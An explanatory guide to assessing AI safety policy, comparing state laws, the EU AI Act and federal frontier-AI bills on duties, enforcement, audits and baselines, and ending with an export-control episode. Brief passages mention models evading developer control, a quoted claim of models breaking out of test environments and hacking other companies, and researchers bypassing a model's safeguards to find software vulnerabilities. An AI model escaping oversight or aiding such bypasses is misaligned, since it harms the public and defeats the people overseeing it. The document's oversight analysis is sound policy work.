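# How to assess what an AI safety policy would change: aims, mechanisms and the comparison of regulation, liability and compute controls

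## What a policy instrument is and which ones AI safety proposals use

AI safety policy consists of the laws, bills and administrative measures governments use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a few feared harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape their operators' control. The field is young. President Biden issued an executive order on the subject in 2023, the European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois adopted laws on the most advanced models in 2025 and 2026.

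AI safety proposals usually state an aim and contain a policy instrument, and readers easily confuse the two. A policy instrument is a specific legal or administrative tool that identifies who must act, what they must do and the penalty for failing to do it. "AI should be safe" is an aim, while "Developers above a set size must publish a safety framework or pay a fine" is an instrument. An analyst can work out whose behaviour the publishing duty would change, but can't do so from the aim alone. When Illinois passed its AI safety law, its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, described it in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* as "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The duties in the law are more modest and concrete: file a statement with the state, publish a document, hire an auditor and report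 incidents.

### What a government draws on

The political scientist Michael Howlett, in *What Is a Policy Instrument?*, describes instruments as techniques of governance that involve either the use of state authority or "its conscious limitation". A government's deliberate choice not to compel companies is therefore a policy instrument, just as a licensing rule is. In the spring of 2026, for example, the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release. In June it settled on a voluntary scheme under which companies may give the government early access, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

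Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, proposed an influential way of sorting instruments in *The Tools of Government* (1983). Hood's ambition was large: Page and McLean, in *Christopher Hood*, a memoir for the British Academy, describe a scheme with room for every instrument available to any government. It sorts them by the resource the government draws on. IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a short guide from the International Public Policy Association, lists four:

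- nodality, a position at the centre of social and information networks
- authority, the official power to command or prohibit
- treasure, which is money or anything that can stand in for it
- organisational capacity, a stock of people and skills

AI policy uses all four. California's Office of Emergency Services relies on nodality when it collects developers' reports of dangerous incidents and, from 2027, sends the legislature an anonymised yearly summary. The European Commission relies on authority when it orders a company to withdraw a model. For treasure, CSIS point to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommends restricting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. Opponents of regulation can therefore use this tool as well as supporters. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation contributes organisation through its agreements to evaluate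 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release.

Hood's scheme is a good early check on a proposal because it draws attention to whether the government has what the proposal requires. For example, a law that relies on officials to test models needs officials with the skills to do so. When the European Commission began enforcing the AI Act, it acknowledged that effective enforcement would also depend on member states designating national authorities and giving them adequate resources (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

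The scheme is less useful for telling AI safety proposals apart, because most of the binding ones rest on authority. A disclosure duty works because the state can punish those who don't disclose, even though it looks like an information tool. Court-ordered damages and export licences for chips also rest on authority, but they work in quite different ways.

### When a rule applies, and to whom

The other main differences between policy instruments are when they apply and at which stage of production. A government can impose a duty that holds before anyone suffers harm, such as testing a model before release, or one that arises only afterwards, such as compensating the victims. A rule can apply to a model's inputs (chips, data centres, electricity, data), to the developer that trains it, or to the people and businesses that use it. The grid below combines the two distinctions, with simple examples.

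| | Inputs | Developers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before harm** | A chipmaker needs a licence to export advanced chips | A developer must publish a safety framework | A company must tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot |
| **After harm** | A cloud company pays damages for renting capacity to an attacker it never checked | A developer pays damages for harm that its model caused | A business pays damages for harm it caused by using a model carelessly |

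Regulatory duties are in the upper row, and in AI safety they fall mostly on developers. For example, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty (a fine without a criminal conviction) of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, 2026). Even if nobody has been harmed, a large developer risks the penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about its risks, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework.

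Liability, in the lower row, is the legal obligation to pay for harm after it has happened. For example, if a model helped someone carry out a poisoning, the victims' families might win damages from its developer. Supporters of liability hope that the prospect of paying will make developers careful in advance. The RAISE Act leaves liability almost unchanged. It creates no private right of action, so private citizens cannot sue over a breach of it, and it preserves people's rights and remedies under existing law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same two provisions. A fine under either law goes to the state and punishes a broken rule, whereas damages go to a victim and depend on the size of the injury.

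Compute controls belong in the upper left cell. "Compute" means computing power, and the standard example of a control is an export licence for advanced chips. Another comes from SB 1047, a California bill that would have made operators of large computing clusters check the identity of their customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and CSIS found that California's later law and New York's put obligations on developers only. A compute control is easy to confuse with a compute threshold, which determines who a law applies to. California's current law requires developers to publish and report if their models exceed a certain amount of training compute, but it does not limit how much computing power anyone may buy or use.

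An instrument's legal label also doesn't reliably show which cell it belongs in. In June 2026 the federal government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two finished models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Although the directive is legally an export control, it restricts the use of models and does not affect the supply of chips.

Many proposals also combine instruments. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, give the federal government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and in ordinary negligence law victims sue over its breach. A power to block releases is regulation before the fact. Overriding state law, which lawyers call preemption, removes existing instruments.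 An assessor has to examine each part separately before judging the whole draft, because the blocking power might reduce a risk that the loss of state laws increases.

### The vocabulary of the laws

Most terms in this debate have precise legal meanings. The three state laws share their main definitions nearly word for word, so the text of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, can represent all three.

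Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Many writers mistake the FLOP for a unit of speed. California's legislature set its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that number, while 100,000 such chips running continuously would need less than twelve days.

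The state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model above that threshold, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, but only the large ones must have a safety framework.

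European law instead refers to providers of general-purpose AI models. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, audio, images or video. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, the model may count as posing "systemic risk", and its provider then has further duties.

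In a safety framework, which the state laws call a frontier AI framework, a developer sets out how it manages, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. California's law requires the framework to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model). The developer must describe its approach to each topic and comply with what it has written, but the law does not set the thresholds.

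"Catastrophic risk" is narrower in these laws than in ordinary speech. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
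- committing a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Each element of the definition excludes some risks. A risk of poisoning 40 people falls below the casualty threshold, as does a risk of a thousand deaths spread across a thousand unconnected incidents. Information from a model does not count if people could find it elsewhere in much the same form. Commentators often shorten the definition to "50 deaths", which omits injuries and makes the laws look narrower than they are. CSIS put the threshold across the American bills at between 50 and 100 deaths, with the higher figure coming from earlier drafts. The European threshold is much lower, since a "serious incident" can be the death of one person, a grave disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation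 of fundamental rights.

### What is in force in December 2026

Of the four laws that recur in discussions of these instruments, only California's law and the European rules bind developers at the start of December 2026. Commentators often speak of all four as current.

- **California, SB 53.** Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in effect since January 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports.
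- **New York, RAISE Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026); it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- **Illinois, SB 315.** Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports; filing and whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and yearly independent audit on 1 January 2028.
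- **European Union, AI Act rules for general-purpose models.** Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) explains.

New York has begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The state opened its registration portal for large developers in November, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration does not yet show how the law works, because no developer has had to publish or report anything under it.

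Under the European rules, models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For models released since then, the Commission can demand documents, examine the model, order safeguards or have it withdrawn. It can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation.

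## Stated aims and actual mechanisms: how to read a proposal

A fine changes a company's behaviour only if the company expects someone to notice a violation and have the power to punish it. These steps are part of the policy's mechanism, the chain of events through which it should change what someone does and so reduce a harm. Press releases usually lead with the aim. When Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, the news release, carried by Targeted News Service, promised "commonsense regulations" and "much-needed oversight" of the most advanced AI development. Either a reporting duty or a ban would fit that description. The bill would create a licensing scheme that requires companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

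### Four questions

Four questions bring out most of a mechanism:

- Who must act?
- What must they do?
- Who decides whether they did it?
- What happens if they did not?

A proposal should say who must act precisely enough for a company to tell whether the rule covers it. "Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations" meets this test, while "the AI industry" leaves it unclear whether a hospital that runs a chatbot is included. A precise threshold also makes it easier to tell whether a company objects to the threshold or to having a rule at all, since a company that finds the threshold too low can propose a higher one.

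The answer to "What must they do?" needs a verb that an outsider could check, such as publish, test, report or hire. No inspector could establish whether a company had "acted responsibly". The rule also needs to define the object of the verb. A duty to publish a safety report could produce two pages or two hundred, unless the rule specifies the contents, the standard of accuracy and how often the developer must update it.

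Someone must then rule, by some criterion, on whether the developer has done its duty. This could be a judge, an agency or a private auditor, and the choice affects how much the decider knows and whose funding it depends on. Informal oversight often lacks this step. For example, several nonprofits grade AI companies on their safety practices, but a bad grade has no legal effect.

The size and likelihood of the consequence both matter. For a company that earns $50 billion a year in revenue, a $1 million fine is about ten minutes' worth. If its managers put the chance of a fine at one in five, the expected cost is $200,000, which is less than many companies would pay to avoid a week's delay to an important product. A fine of $1 million for every day of violation, as some federal bills propose, would reach $365 million in a year, or about 0.7 percent of that company's revenue, while a power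 to block the release would put the whole product at risk.

A proposal can fail at any of these points. The White House's voluntary early-access scheme identifies the companies and the action, but a company that declines has broken no rule, so there is no breach to judge or punish. Any effect has to come from something else, such as a company's wish to stay on good terms with the government.

### The assumptions behind a mechanism

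A proposal can answer all four questions on paper and still fail, because it needs people, methods or institutions that don't exist. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, offer a way to find those needs. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and they begin by dividing a proposal into four parts:

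- **Why govern:** the objective, such as protecting people from catastrophic risks.
- **What to govern:** the broad area, such as the testing of models.
- **Who governs:** the actors who use the tools.
- **How to govern:** the tools themselves.

CSET's analysts call a goal without means "merely an aspiration" and means without a goal a prescription with no clear purpose. The parts of a proposal must also fit together, since the people in charge must be able to use the tools. The analyst then lists what the proposal assumes to be true. CSET's analysts look for these assumptions by asking which risks are important, who should have primary oversight, who is assigned tasks and can perform them, and whether the tools would achieve the objectives.

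CSET's "who governs" is a different question from "who must act?", and one of its test cases shows why the distinction is useful. In October 2023, OpenAI published its approach to frontier risk at the British government's request. In CSET's breakdown, the actors who govern are mostly OpenAI's own teams, with some outside testers and a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. OpenAI is therefore both the party that must act and the main judge of whether it has. The approach also assigned research on controlling superhuman AI to a "Superalignment" team, which later disbanded. The proposal depended on that team continuing to exist, but nobody outside the company could require OpenAI to keep it.

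The other four test cases were a plan from the AI Now Institute and two allied civil society groups, an academic paper on frontier regulation, California's SB 1047 and a framework from members of Congress. Narayanan and colleagues found that most of the five considered skilled people, and established processes and frameworks, important for making AI governance work. The proposals did not agree on which techniques best reduce the risks. CSET advises that governments can act on shared assumptions before choosing among proposals, for example by training people who can evaluate models.

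That advice is sensible, but the agreement behind it is weak evidence for any of the five proposals, because almost every regulatory scheme needs skilled staff. The proposals differ on which step would actually reduce a risk, and the method can identify that open question but not answer it. CSET's analysts chose five American cases without presenting them as representative or judging their merits. They also left out when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of measures.

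A plan can fail because its steps are in the wrong order. OpenAI has since published a blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical markup of that blueprint, describes it as a list of obligations that is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The blueprint's most important requirements include evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits, all of which depend on evaluation methods and other groundwork that do not yet exist. A law could require the audits next year, but the auditors would have no agreed way to conduct them.

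Proposals that rely on audits also assume that enough auditors exist, which is doubtful. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, starts from the premise that there is no independent private market for checking AI developers yet, and concludes that the government must do the checking first and hand it over gradually if a healthy market develops. A reader who rejects that conclusion needs to explain who else would carry out the first audits.

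### One aim, two Californian mechanisms

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 with the same broad aim of preventing catastrophes from the most powerful AI models, but the bills required different things of developers. Both used the same compute threshold, though SB 1047 also required that the training had cost more than $100 million.

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required a developer to protect a covered model against theft, write a safety protocol and build the capability to shut the model down promptly, all before training began. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

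SB 53 relies instead on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's study *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A large developer must follow its own published framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law contains no general ban on releasing a dangerous model.

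Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives a novice substantial help in growing a dangerous pathogen, and that users can easily get round the safeguards. Under SB 1047, the legal question would have been whether releasing the model created an unreasonable risk, and the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release. Under SB 53, whether the release is legal depends on the developer's own framework. If the company has promised to hold back models with this ability, releasing this one breaks the law. If it has promised only to consider further safeguards, it can consider them, publish a summary of its assessment and release the model.

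SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have, but its fines are easier to impose. In its final form, SB 1047's main fines would have applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. For later violations it was 30 percent. SB 53's maximum is only $1 million per violation, but the state can seek it over a missing document, before anyone has been harmed.

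The two mechanisms also give courts different tasks. SB 1047 would have required courts to decide what reasonable care means for a technology whose testing methods remain unsettled. Under SB 53, a court can compare a company's conduct with the company's own document, which is easier but gives developers an incentive to promise little. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 through a document that covers its practices only in general terms.

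The shutdown duty has since returned in Congress. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. On the same day, 23 July 2026, other members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend a model. A developer can obey such an order only if it has the capability to suspend the model, and that capability is of little use to the public if only the developer may decide to use it.

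### The audit gap in the Great American AI Act draft

A detailed and serious bill can also lack an answer. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It takes much of its transparency section from SB 53 and adds a system of licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations.

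According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. It would also have to hire an auditor licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and give the auditor sufficient access to company materials. CAISI could revoke the licence if the auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The auditor would check whether the developer was following its framework, assess whether the framework was adequate, and report to CAISI. It could also refer violations to the US attorney general, or to state attorneys general who had opted in.

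Checking whether a developer follows its safety framework is a separate job from judging whether the framework is adequate. Suppose a framework requires one test a year of whether the developer's model can help someone make biological weapons, and the developer runs that test. If an auditor finds that the model changes every few weeks, so that a yearly test is nearly worthless, the developer has complied with an inadequate framework.

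The draft leaves unclear whether a developer must act on an auditor's recommendations. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, notes that CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. But a developer that met both requirements might not have to do anything meaningful about the recommendations. IAPP's *A Bipartisan Blockbuster Bill on AI*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, adds that the draft relies on private audits after training and gives no federal agency the power to block a model's release.

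The draft gives CAISI broad power to write rules for the audit system, and the agency might use that power to require developers to correct what auditors find. Bullock considers this a poor substitute for a clear provision, since courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language. Trahan's office has indicated that it may fix the problem in a later draft. Despite the gap, Bullock regards the draft as the best federal framework to date. An adverse report could still embarrass a developer or give a regulator grounds to ask for new powers, but only if people outside the audit system choose to act.

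Obernolte and Trahan closed part of the gap in July, when they turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. The summary contains no equivalent step for an auditor that finds inadequate safeguards but no imminent catastrophic risk, as most bad findings would presumably be. New minimum requirements for frameworks might catch some of these cases if the government made them strict enough.

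Under the July bill, auditors would accept a developer's mitigation if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would therefore have to estimate the benefits as well as the risk, and a very profitable or medically useful model could pass with a level of risk that would make a less useful one fail.

### Three federal bills at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had three substantial proposals on frontier AI before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a survey in the newsletter Transformer, compares Schiff's MONITOR Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE draft comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the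 government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The table applies the four questions to them. The entries marked "July" come from the sponsors' summary of the earlier FRONTIER bill and show how that version filled in the details.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must act?** | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers; July: anyone training a model above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies |
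| **What must they do?** | Meet federal safety standards, publish safety frameworks, report incidents and accept government testing before internal or external deployment | Obtain approval before releasing a model | Undergo evaluation, without binding federal safety standards; July: publish reports and report incidents, with frameworks and yearly audits for larger developers |
| **Who decides whether they did?** | Government evaluators inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary | The new regulator, with independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations and the new regulator |
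| **What happens if they did not?** | Blocked release, civil penalties, emergency orders, and liability for unintended harm to others | No approval, so no release | The government can block a dangerous model; July: up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

The bills differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. MONITOR keeps a model off the market until it is approved, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay every release. The same regulator would let dangerous models through under FRONTIER, which allows release unless the government steps in. The choice among the bills depends partly on which failure a reader fears more, and partly on whether the danger begins only at release. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as requiring approval for release, while SAFE's evaluators would also test models before a company used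 them internally.

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation defends the July version's reliance on private auditors. He argues that a law should remain flexible as capabilities and good practice change, so he prefers having licensed auditors judge each framework to writing detailed technical standards into the statute. This is a good argument against writing a specific test into law, because models may soon make the test obsolete. It is less persuasive against SAFE, where an agency would set the standards and could presumably revise them without a new act of Congress. Private auditors might allow faster revision and more varied methods, but relying on them means depending on a market that barely exists.

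July's bill has three tiers of duties, according to its sponsors' summary. Any developer that trains a frontier model must provide transparency and incident reports. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also needs a framework and a yearly compliance audit. Only developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending need a verification organisation that continuously assesses whether their safeguards are adequate. The duty to refer an imminent danger falls on the verification organisations, so it would produce no warnings about models from developers below the top tier.

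The most unusual power is in SAFE, under which CAISI could require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development and with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In their reading, CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

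This provision would give CAISI a power, but developers would have no duty to limit anything until CAISI told them to, and a reluctant CAISI might never do so. CAISI would also need a way to measure what it limits. If a company may increase its models' capabilities by 20 percent in a quarter, someone has to decide what the 20 percent measures. Officials can count inputs such as computing power more easily, but a cap on computing power would not stop a company from improving its models through better algorithms.

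The other difficulty is time, which CSET's method leaves out. SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its measures would not begin until 18 months after the president signed the bill. Some delay is practical because an agency needs time to recruit evaluators and write standards. The July version of FRONTIER gave officials 180 days to write its three main sets of rules, which is quicker but leaves less time to get them right.

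SAFE's emergency power only partly covers the gap. The Secretary can stop a dangerous model only after learning about it, and the evaluators best placed to give a warning would not yet be inside the companies. Events could also overtake the bill in the meantime. In the eight months between Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 and the appearance of these proposals, the federal government went from dismissing the national security risks of AI to restricting a model by export control.

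None of the three is close to becoming law. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy are still seeking comments on SAFE. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the original FRONTIER bill has been with House committees since 23 July. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes SAFE as a minimum that states could add to. The answers in the table will probably change as the sponsors negotiate.

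### What a weak law can leave behind

Supporters of modest laws can reasonably object that a law with few duties and small fines may change little in its first year and still prove valuable, because it can build expertise in government, establish a norm or leave powers for a later government to use. Each of these effects has its own mechanism, which evidence can support or undermine.

Bullock argues that AI may have extremely serious implications for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Serious regulation may then become necessary, and only the federal government has the resources and constitutional standing to carry it out. Because no government can build the required expertise in days or months, Bullock concludes that the federal government should start now, even with a programme whose immediate benefits are small.

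The weak point is the link between passing a modest law and acquiring the right skills. An office that files companies' documents may not get any better at testing models for dangerous abilities. It also needs money. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The July FRONTIER bill created a new under secretary to run the system, but the sponsors' summary includes no budget for the office. One commentary on the bill is titled *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

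Good evidence of growing expertise would include the number of technical staff an agency hired and kept, the evaluations they completed and how quickly they understood a new incident. The strongest evidence would be a later, more demanding programme that the same staff ran well. An analyst should also compare the agency with what it would have become without the policy. CAISI already evaluates models under voluntary agreements, so not all of its future skill could be attributed to a new law.

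The claim about norms has some direct support. According to Bullock, the drafters of the Great American AI Act copied parts of its transparency section almost word for word from SB 53, and the corresponding provisions in New York and Illinois are substantially identical. California's modest law plainly influenced other legislators. Whether it influenced developers is harder to tell, because OpenAI published a framework for managing severe risks in 2023, two years before SB 53. To some extent the law codified what leading companies were already doing. The evidence would be more convincing if a company that the law does not cover adopted the practice, or if a covered company went well beyond the minimum and gave the law as its reason.

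The timing of a policy is not enough to show why it was adopted. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Illinois had enacted an audit requirement in July, so the sequence is consistent with a norm spreading from a state to the federal government, but it is equally consistent with officials reacting to a year of AI incidents. When she presented the SAFE outline, Jacobs pointed to companies whose "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Internal documents or officials' own accounts might show which explanation is right.

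Dormant powers have the most dramatic evidence in their favour. The Commerce Department based its directive of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's models on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018, before ChatGPT existed. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) treats the directive as a significant new application of the law. Bullock explains that it forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Fable 5 entirely.

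Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to a licensing regime in practice. Someone who applied the four questions only to the June order would have found a voluntary scheme with no consequences. But officials could impose a consequence under a different statute, so a full assessment has to include the powers they already hold.

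The same episode shows the problem with relying on old powers. Bullock describes a government that was apparently caught by surprise and acted under potentially questionable legal authority, with no due process for the company. Defenders of a new law who claim it would leave officials with a useful power should be able to identify that power in the text, describe a plausible situation in which officials would use it, and explain why existing law would not be enough. If the power survived a court challenge, that would be further evidence.

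A new law can also remove dormant powers. The Great American AI Act draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The July FRONTIER bill offered more orderly emergency powers than export law does: provisional orders that expire after 45 days, final orders that expire after 90 days unless renewed, and a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the restriction. It also made those orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a later government could not have used older powers for that purpose.

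## The baseline: what would happen without the policy

Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors from January 2028. Even if they all do, the law may have had no effect, because they might have hired auditors anyway. Policy analysts call the world without a policy the baseline. A policy's effect is the difference between the world with the policy and the baseline at the same date, which can be very different from the change between today and that date.

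Suppose four of ten developers use outside auditors now, and nine do so three years after a law requires it, an increase of five. The law's effect is only one developer if eight would have used auditors by then anyway, and seven if commercial pressure would have cut the number to two. A policy's effect is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the outcome with the policy and Y₀ is the outcome without it at the same moment. Nobody can observe both, so at least one has to be an estimate.

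To estimate what would happen without the policy, an analyst can assume that present conditions would continue (a fixed baseline) or forecast how laws, technology and company practice would change (a moving baseline). A fixed baseline is simpler and often good enough for a short period in a settled industry, but AI policy is not settled. When Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act draft in early June 2026, Illinois's audit law was awaiting the governor's signature, the government had not yet used export controls to block a model, and the White House had no agreement with developers on audits. All three had changed by December.

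A moving baseline gives the analyst more freedom to reach a convenient answer. A bill's supporter can forecast that voluntary safety work will collapse, and an opponent that it will steadily improve. It helps to state the forecast openly and try more than one. The analyst should also say whether the baseline assumes only that this bill is absent or that there is no prospect of any legislation. If companies make voluntary promises partly to keep Congress from acting, those promises might weaken without that threat.

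### What developers have promised

Developers' own safety frameworks are part of the baseline for almost any new rule. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons for each of the 780 scores.

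Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion. It was 54 percent, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
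| Treatment: safeguards and their monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

These gaps suggest where a law could add most. In governance, it could raise standards considerably by requiring every company to do what at least one already promises. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis would be harder to improve this way, because making the best existing practice universal would still leave companies with a score of 39 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

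A low score doesn't prove that a company does little about safety, because Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-authored the study, so the scores partly measure how closely companies match one group's ideal.

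An analyst can learn more about the baseline from the frameworks' wording than from their scores. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues note that even where California's law makes a framework binding, it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. An analyst therefore shouldn't treat a published framework as a legal limit on what its developer would do under pressure.

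### What the federal government can already do

The effect of a licensing bill such as the MONITOR Act is only what it would add to the powers officials already have. The government has already taken a model off the market without such a law, so the bill's power to keep a dangerous model off the market is less new than it appears.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended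 both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a transaction. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model and considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

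Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises more doubts. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But a person who prompts Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the letter itself restricted foreign nationals of every country. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the department's reading.

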